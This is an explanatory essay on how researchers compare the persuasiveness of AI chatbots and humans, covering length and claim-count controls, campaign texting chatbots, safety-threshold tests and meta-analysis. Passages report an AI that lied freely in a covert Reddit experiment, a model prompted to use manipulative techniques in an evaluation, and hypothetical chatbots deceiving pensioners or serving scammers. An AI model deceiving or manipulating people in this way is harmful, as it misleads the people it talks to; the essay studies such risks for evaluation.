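The delay was easy to control, since the software could hold back each reply for a randomly drawn time. Length was harder, because some models consistently wrote more than the researchers asked for and others wrote less. The researchers therefore recalculated each model's requested length every day:

**Requested length = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)**

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. The formula gives the average length the remaining messages need for the final average to equal E.

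Suppose E is 51 words and a model always writes 20% more than requested. To keep the example short, assume the researchers correct it only twice.

| Share of sample collected | Average so far | New request | What the model then writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 51.0 | 61.2 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| 70% | 57.7 | 35.4 | 42.4 |
| 100% | 53.1 | – | – |

At the 40% mark, for example, the new request is (51 − 0.4 × 61.2) ÷ 0.6 = 44.2 words. The model still writes more than requested, but its final average is only 4% too long instead of 20%. The real constrained AI ended at 55 words, a little above its target of 51 and close to the debaters' 54.

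The method matches only averages, not individual messages. In the example, people who take part early talk to a much wordier AI than those who take part late. A debater may also use ten words for a greeting and 120 for the objection that matters most, while a model asked for the same length every time may vary its length less. If so, the constrained AI was at a small disadvantage despite the equal averages.

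### Counting checkable claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think that writing more makes an AI more persuasive because the extra text contains more facts. They used an automated system to find the checkable claims in each conversation, such as a figure for the cost of pensions. The unconstrained AI made about 37 per conversation and the constrained AI about 12.

Claims fell by about two-thirds, while words per message fell by more than four-fifths. Unless the constrained conversations had about 1.7 times as many turns, the AI must have made more claims per word under the limit. This may be why its persuasive effect fell by only 30%.

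Persuadees' ratings also suggest that information mattered. The limits lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell 6 to 7 points.

The researchers then compared 13 groups of conversations, each with a different type of human or AI persuader. Groups with more claims per conversation had larger persuasive effects, with an R² of 0.89. An R² of 1 would mean that the number of claims predicted every group's average effect perfectly, and 0 would mean that it didn't help predict them. The analysis used a logarithmic scale for the number of claims, so each doubling is associated with the same increase in persuasion. If making fewer claims explains the constrained AI's entire loss of 4.2 points, each halving of the number of claims reduced its effect by about 2.6 points.

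#### What 13 averages can show

Claim counts are a good guide to which types of persuader did best in this study, but the correlation doesn't show that adding claims to a conversation would make it more persuasive, because the groups differed in many other ways, including preparation, pay and, for the AI, the model. Debaters who have spent about eight hours researching the ten issues will make more claims than laypeople who have just seen the topic, but they will also know which objections to expect.

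Averages also leave out most of the variation between conversations, so a pattern that holds almost perfectly across 13 averages can still be a poor predictor of how any one person will respond.

The researchers report nearly the same fit among the human groups (0.89) and the AI groups (0.90), so the pattern isn't just a difference between people and machines. But the first two experiments had only four human groups. If each is one point on the graph, chance would produce a fit of 0.89 or better about 6% of the time.

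A further analysis of individual conversations adjusted for the number of claims. After this adjustment, humans were 0.9 points behind AI when the data excluded the constrained version and 1.4 points ahead when the data included it. Neither difference was statistically significant. This would be expected if the number of claims explained the AI's lead, but that number wasn't randomly assigned. A curious person who asks many questions will receive more claims, and may have been easier to persuade anyway.

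Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had already come closer to showing cause by randomly assigning AI persuaders one of several strategies. Persuaders told to provide facts and evidence were 2.3 points more persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as they could. But such instructions change more than the number of claims. A cleaner test would keep message length and delay fixed and randomly assign the same model to use few claims or many.

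Even if claims cause persuasion, it isn't clear how. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possibilities: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the second is right, a person who could work out early which argument to use would have an advantage and might not need 37 claims.

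Accuracy seems to matter less than quantity. Counting only accurate claims predicted the groups' effects less well than counting all claims, with an R² of 0.75. Persuadees also seemed largely unable to spot false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much persuadees felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. A careful debater who leaves out a statistic they can't remember exactly may therefore be less persuasive without being trusted more.

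#### Confident wording as a rival explanation

The revised version of the quiz study with paid persuaders, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), tested whether five features of the text could explain Claude's lead. When the researchers analysed all five together, words expressing total certainty still had a significant role, but the number of words did not.

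This result is weaker evidence than it seems against length as an explanation for Claude's lead. The analysis attributed about 1.4 points of the lead to words of certainty and 4.8 points to the number of words, but the confidence interval for the second estimate runs from −1.4 to 10.9, so length could explain most of the lead or none of it. The estimate is probably so imprecise because Claude wrote about five times as much as the humans, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of other differences between Claude and the humans.

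The quiz study's evidence for confident wording is also mixed, because DeepSeek used words of certainty more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. In the live-chat experiments, adjusting for confident and hesitant wording did not reduce the AI's lead.

Each explanation could be right in its own setting. A quiz taker who has two or three minutes to choose between two answers may reasonably rely on how sure the other person sounds. A 14-minute conversation about the pension age has room for dozens of facts, and sounding certain isn't enough to fill that time. Liu and colleagues did not count checkable claims, so their study can't test the explanations against each other.

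The number of claims can't explain every AI success either. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than crowdworkers when it had personal facts about its opponent, even though it wrote less than they did.

### Whether slowing the AI is fair

Equal length is a sensible condition for testing who argues better. Without it, a mediocre writer with unlimited space could beat a good one limited to two sentences, and we would learn little about their skill. The tie suggests that, per message, the AI argued about as well as the coached debaters.

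Equal length is also realistic where the medium limits both sides. On the telephone, the unconstrained AI's 294-word reply would take about two minutes to say at 150 words a minute. A human debater could speak just as fast, whereas debaters in the chat managed about 34 words a minute, including reading and thinking time. The constrained AI may therefore be a better guide to a phone call than the unconstrained one, although speech differs from typing in other ways. The same applies to text messages, where few people would read 294 words from a stranger, and to covert accounts, whose operators might slow them down to make them look human.

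But in an ordinary text chat, nobody has a reason to make an AI wait 92 seconds. Speed and volume are part of what it offers, just as training is part of what a debater offers. The unconstrained AI did change people's attitudes more. The tie under constraint helps explain why, but it doesn't make that win unfair.

Equalising also has no natural stopping point. Hackenburg and colleagues removed the AI's advantage in speed but not its advantage in knowledge. Someone could object to that too and limit the AI to the facts each debater had memorised. If researchers kept removing whatever helped the AI, they would eventually get a tie with any group of humans, and they would learn nothing from it about who is more persuasive in practice.

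The "human speed" in this experiment also partly reflects the platform's rules. People could not paste prepared text or type while waiting, so they wrote 54 words in 95 seconds while composing every reply from scratch. With looser rules, they would probably have written more, and the researchers would have allowed the constrained AI more words too.

### Giving the humans more instead

Researchers could also test the claim-count explanation by leaving the AI alone and helping the humans produce more claims. The constrained AI does worse with fewer claims, but part of its loss may come from having to write in an unfamiliar way. That objection would not apply if debaters did much better with more claims.

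More time would help human persuaders most with written messages, because the reader never sees how long the writer took. A consultant with two weeks can check facts and discard weak drafts. In live chat, extra time soon becomes a problem because the other person is waiting. Typing 294 words at 40 words a minute takes more than seven minutes, and most strangers would leave before the second reply.

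A team of five or six debaters, each writing at their usual pace, could produce about 294 words in 95 seconds. They would need someone to divide up the points and remove repetition. At £30 an hour each, the writers alone would cost up to £180 an hour. The result also couldn't show how persuasive any one debater was, because it would measure the whole team.

**Prepared text** that debaters can insert and adapt during the chat is the most practical option, but it would take a lot of preparation. Debaters would need 370 claims, 37 for each of the ten issues, and the eight hours of paid research before the first experiment would allow only about 78 seconds per claim. They would need several more days, or a researcher to help them.

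An experiment could randomly give half the debaters such a collection and let the rest type as before, with both groups facing the unconstrained AI. If the claim-count explanation is right, debaters who send about 37 claims should come close to the AI. If they send that many and still trail by 4 points, the AI must be doing something else better, such as choosing the right fact for each person. Persuadees might also find pasted paragraphs impersonal, so the researchers would need to check whether the debaters had adapted them to each person's objections.

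## Which comparison answers which question

Whether a comparison between AI and humans is fair depends on what the researcher wants to know. A test of skill should put both sides under the same conditions. A campaign considering replacing its volunteers with AI should compare the AI with whatever voters get now, which may be nothing. A developer checking whether a model has become dangerously persuasive should test it at full strength against very good human persuaders.

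All three questions apply to campaign texting, for example. Before the 2026 US midterms, several companies sold chatbots that text with voters. A person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when a voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. In that year's Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a chatbot supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted undecided voters, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. It introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about her record.

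### Does the AI have more skill?

To test whether a chatbot is better at this than a volunteer, the campaign could wait for voters to reply and then randomly assign each to one or the other. Both would use the same approved material and message length, and volunteers could paste in prepared answers. The campaign would also have to slow the chatbot down, because a volunteer with several conversations open may take much longer to reply. Tom Carroll, who runs the texting company Convos, told NPR that its chatbots reply within 30 seconds.

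Equal message length doesn't guarantee an equal amount of text. In the live-chat experiments, an AI held to human length and speed tied with the coached debaters, but Hackenburg and colleagues report that its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the debaters' averaged 4.7. The AI averaged 55 words per message and the debaters 59, so the AI wrote about 350 words per conversation and the debaters about 280. The debaters therefore had the same effect with a fifth less text. They may have argued slightly better, or the AI may have been better at keeping people talking, which is also part of persuasion. Fixing the number of turns would make the amounts of text equal, but it would also stop either side from benefiting from its ability to keep people talking.

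The answer would apply only to the people who took part. The chatbot might beat this campaign's volunteers and still lose to professional organisers under the same rules.

### What changes if AI replaces today's persuaders?

A campaign manager can gain from a chatbot that is less skilled than the volunteers, because it can talk to more people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) says that one real campaign reported a 1.7% reply rate for its chatbots. The other numbers in this example are invented. If a campaign texts a million voters and gets the same reply rate, it has 17,000 people to talk to. Volunteers with time for 2,000 conversations who win over 6% of those people gain 120 supporters. A chatbot that talks to all 17,000 and wins over 5% gains 850.

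How much the campaign benefits depends on what the remaining 15,000 people would have received without the chatbot.

| What the other 15,000 would have received | Supporters won without AI | Supporters won with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 120 | 850 | +730 |
| A prepared answer that wins over 3 in 100 | 570 | 850 | +280 |
| A conversation with a volunteer | 1,020 | 850 | −170 |

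The chatbot is equally persuasive in every row, but in the last one the campaign would be better off without it. Tappin argues that anyone measuring chatbots' effect on society should use this kind of baseline, meaning whatever people would have been doing otherwise. In the research he reviews, recent chatbots consistently have large effects compared with no persuasion and smaller ones compared with a fixed text. Comparisons with video advertisements give mixed results.

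For most voters on a texting list, the realistic alternative to talking with an AI is no conversation. *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters* compares voters who received ordinary texts with voters who didn't. In Rhode Island, at least 10% of texted voters updated their registration, compared with 9% of the others, and in Ohio the figures were 5% and 4%. The difference of about one percentage point shows how little a text may achieve across everyone who receives it, although updating a registration isn't the same as changing one's mind.

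Both sides should also work as they usually would in this comparison. The chatbot can reply instantly. The campaign should assign voters to a chatbot or a volunteer before sending the first text, because who is texting may affect which voters reply. In California and North Dakota, campaigns using a virtual assistant have to disclose it in their first message. That may put people off, although someone behind one texting start-up says in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that some people seem more willing to reply when they know it's an AI. In the example's first row, the chatbot would match the volunteers' 120 supporters even if its reply rate fell to 0.24%.

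An experiment that compared everyone texted would have to be enormous, because the first row's gain of 730 supporters is only 0.073% of the million voters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need survey answers from about 7 million people in each group, if they asked only afterwards and about half supported the candidate. Measuring the reply rate and the conversation's effect separately would be more practical. The campaign could count how many people reply to each version of the first text, then randomly assign those who reply to a persuasive or neutral conversation. Multiplying the reply rate by the effect of the conversation gives the effect per person texted.

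The EU's AI Act raises the same problem of what to compare AI with. It bans manipulative AI techniques that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. Tappin points out that neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" means. Suppose a chatbot deceives a pensioner into donating money they can't afford, and a dishonest human fundraiser would have got the same donation. The chatbot caused the decision if the comparison is no contact, but not if it is the fundraiser.

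### Has a model passed a safety threshold?

If a developer promises extra precautions once a model becomes more persuasive than the best humans, a weak human comparison group could cause a false alarm, because a model can beat crowdworkers and still be far below champions. Restricting the AI could lead the developer to miss that the model has passed the threshold, since a model that loses when limited to 51 words per reply may be more persuasive than the best humans when it can write freely.

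The developer could still start with ordinary people to save money. If the model at full strength can't beat them, it is unlikely to beat champions, so there is no need to recruit any. If it wins easily, the next step is to recruit people selected by results and give them time to prepare.

For the texting chatbot, a safety test should ignore most of the campaign's own rules, such as short messages, approved material and disclosure, because someone else could run the same model without them. The model might therefore exceed the threshold even if this campaign's texts win hardly any votes.

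Developers sometimes compare their models with written information rather than with human persuaders. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants discussed a question about public policy, finance or health with the model for at least five turns, while the control group turned over cards with information that favoured one answer. This design can show whether the model changes beliefs and behaviour more than one-sided reading material does, but not whether it is more persuasive than a skilled person.

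The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in both conditions. In one, they told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the other, they told it not to deceive people or make things up. A test of the model's full persuasive ability would include the first condition. But the model's use of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict its success, so allowing it to manipulate people may not make it more persuasive. Developers would need to try several sets of instructions and then retest the most persuasive one on new people.

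Linch considers the covert Reddit experiment more realistic in one respect, because its AI lied freely and anyone using AI for serious harm would probably let it lie too. Researchers can't ethically copy everything such a person might do. Akbulut and colleagues say inducing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible. A responsible test may therefore underestimate how persuasive a model would be when used by someone without those limits.

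The best human persuaders may also be the wrong threshold for some dangers. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that texting chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day. A scammer with a model no more persuasive than the average person could do a lot of damage at that rate. For that danger, developers would do better to measure how many people one operator could deceive with a given budget.

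### What happens when researchers pool different opponents

An average across studies that used different human comparison groups doesn't clearly answer any of these questions. Suppose an AI always has a persuasive effect of 9 points, and three studies compare it with humans whose effects are 5, 9 and 13 points. The AI's leads are 4, 0 and −4 points, which average to zero. If researchers then publish three more studies with the 5-point humans, the average lead rises to 2 points, although the AI is no more persuasive than before.

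The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues has this problem because its average combines very different human comparisons. The average difference between AI and humans was 0.02 standard deviations of the outcome in the AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Five of the twelve comparisons, with 79% of the participants, tested AI against finished material (videos, covert propaganda and official vaccination messages). Five more tested it against crowdworkers, and the last two against human-written stories about health.

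The AI's average lead across the twelve results is a poor guide to what any one study will find. About 76% of the variation between the results reflects real differences rather than chance. If the results had roughly equal weight, the published figures imply that the AI's true lead varies between set-ups with a standard deviation of about 0.11, five times the average lead. A new comparison could then plausibly find anything from a human lead of 0.2 to an AI lead of 0.25.

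Hölbling and colleagues recorded many features of each study, including the AI model, the topic and the length of the messages, but not who the humans were. That omission may have affected their other results. In an analysis that combined model, topic and format, Claude appeared less persuasive than GPT-4. Two of the three Claude comparisons were with videos, so Claude may just have been compared with more persuasive material.

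The same analysis found GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. It estimated five effects from only twelve results, and the researchers warn that it may fit the data too closely. Tadepalli uses the meta-analysis to help explain why newer models in live conversation are becoming more persuasive than humans. The combined analysis does favour conversation over single messages, but its ranking of the models does not support the idea that newer ones are more persuasive.

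Hölbling and colleagues recommend moving away from asking whether AI or humans are more persuasive in general. A meta-analysis could report separate averages for laypeople, finished professional material and experts working live, once there are enough studies of each.

### Why experiments and elections seem to disagree

Researchers and commentators disagree about how much AI's success in experiments matters outside them. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues claimed that AI was a better conversational persuader than the most prepared, incentivised and expert humans they could recruit (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 462*). In the November revision, they limited the claim to text conversation and the experts they had tested.

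Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October, put AI much lower. He distinguishes four levels of persuasive ability:

- The median person.
- The median professional doing their own job, such as a salesperson making a sale.
- The best humans, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person.
- Superhuman persuasion, which is meaningfully better than all of these in several important ways.

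Linch's best guess is that current AI falls somewhere between the median person and the median professional. This doesn't directly contradict the live-chat results, because he defines persuasion much more broadly, to include winning attention, building relationships, mass persuasion and inventing new ideologies. An AI could beat champion debaters in a 14-minute chat and still be worse than a median professional across this wider set of skills.

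Linch gives the experiments less weight than his overall impression that AI persuasion has had little effect in the world. That impression is relevant to whether AI could replace a professional, whose job includes finding an audience. It is weaker evidence about AI's persuasive ability, because real-world impact also depends on how many organisations use AI for persuasion and how well they use it.

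Simon thinks changing a view someone already holds is even harder than winning their attention. The live-chat experiments give mixed evidence on this. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. But among people who answered the follow-up survey, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which left AI 1.5 points ahead.

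Tadepalli goes further than Simon and argues that persuasion in studies doesn't carry over to the real world. He points to the 2026 midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, but if AI persuasion by Republicans had been effective, there should have been a late swing toward Republicans.

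The advertising figures are weak evidence about chatbots. An advertisement made with AI is still a fixed message, and the experiments in which AI beat the experts used live conversation. Election results also depend on many things besides advertising, and a party may spend heavily because it expects to lose.

Tadepalli's evidence on texting is more relevant. Of the 1.7% who replied, he reports that only 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about one in 300 of the voters targeted. NPR reports a higher reply rate, 5–10%, from Marty Santalucia of the texting firm Vector Political. But he also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 texts. Some people may have received several texts, and some replies may not have led to a conversation, but on either figure most texts didn't lead to one.

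These rates help explain how AI could be very persuasive in conversation and still have no visible effect on election results. If 1.7% of the people texted reply to a chatbot, and it changes the votes of a tenth of them, it changes the votes of 0.17% of everyone texted. Nobody could detect a swing that small in polls that were off by four points. The lack of a visible swing is good evidence that AI did not transform the midterms, but it can't show that the chatbots failed to persuade the people who talked to them.

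Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. They used models from 2024 or earlier, and many struggled to attract any real audience. This supports his point about attention, but we can't infer from it what would have happened if people had listened.

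He adds that study participants volunteer their attention and trust the AI by default. He is clearly right about attention. On trust, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. They agree that reach may limit AI's influence and that 14-minute conversations are hard to reproduce outside paid surveys, but note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that runs one of those chatbots wouldn't need to win its users' attention first, so low reply rates to campaign texts are a poor guide to how much influence it could have.

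### What a study should report about its humans

Readers can judge which question a study answers only if they know who the humans were and what they could do. Most of what *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report about human baselines applies equally well to persuasion.

| What the standard asks for | What to report in a persuasion study |
|---|---|
| Number of people, qualifications and recruitment | How many persuaders and messages there were, as well as how many persuadees, and whether the researchers selected by results |
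| Human performance statistics | The average effect, the spread between persuaders, and the group behind any percentile |
| A reason for summarising humans and AI differently | Why a study compares, for example, the AI's average with the best human message |
| Differences between the human and AI tests | Message length, reply speed, choice of topics, dates, and whether a computer randomly assigned persuadees to AI or humans |
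| Resources available to the humans | Pay, bonuses, preparation time, practice, internet access and rules on pasting |
| An explanation if there is no human baseline | What the AI was compared with instead, and why |

Persuasion studies should also report how the researchers chose the AI model and its instructions, including how many versions they tried.

Developers often leave such details out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report. In persuasion, OpenAI likewise did not explain how it chose its "persuasive" Reddit replies, though one more sentence could have done so.

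### People AI has yet to face

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and they acknowledge that these groups may do better than debaters and canvassers. Each group would need a different experiment. Salespeople are judged by what people buy, so researchers should let the people being persuaded spend their own money. Negotiators have to give something up to get something in return, so the value of the deal would be a better measure than a change in attitude.

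Politicians usually persuade people who already know who they are, which can help or hurt them. An anonymous chat would remove that effect. Researchers could measure it by telling a random half of the people they talk to the politician's name and comparing the results.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that rapport and a person's standing may matter more in courtrooms and face-to-face negotiations than in text. An AI can speak too, but it can't easily have a reputation with the people present or a personal stake in the outcome.

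Friends and doctors may be the most important omission, because people often turn to them before making a decision. Researchers could ask each persuadee to bring a friend, then randomly assign the persuadee to discuss an issue with that friend, someone else's friend or an AI. The difference between the two human conditions would show how much the relationship adds. Friends often share opinions, so researchers would have to choose issues on which they disagree. A similar experiment could compare a patient's own doctor with an unfamiliar one and with an AI.

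This comparison also matters for the texting campaign, because a campaign choosing between a chatbot and its volunteers could instead ask its supporters to text people they know. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects* reports large increases in turnout from texts between friends, though voting is a different outcome from changing one's mind.
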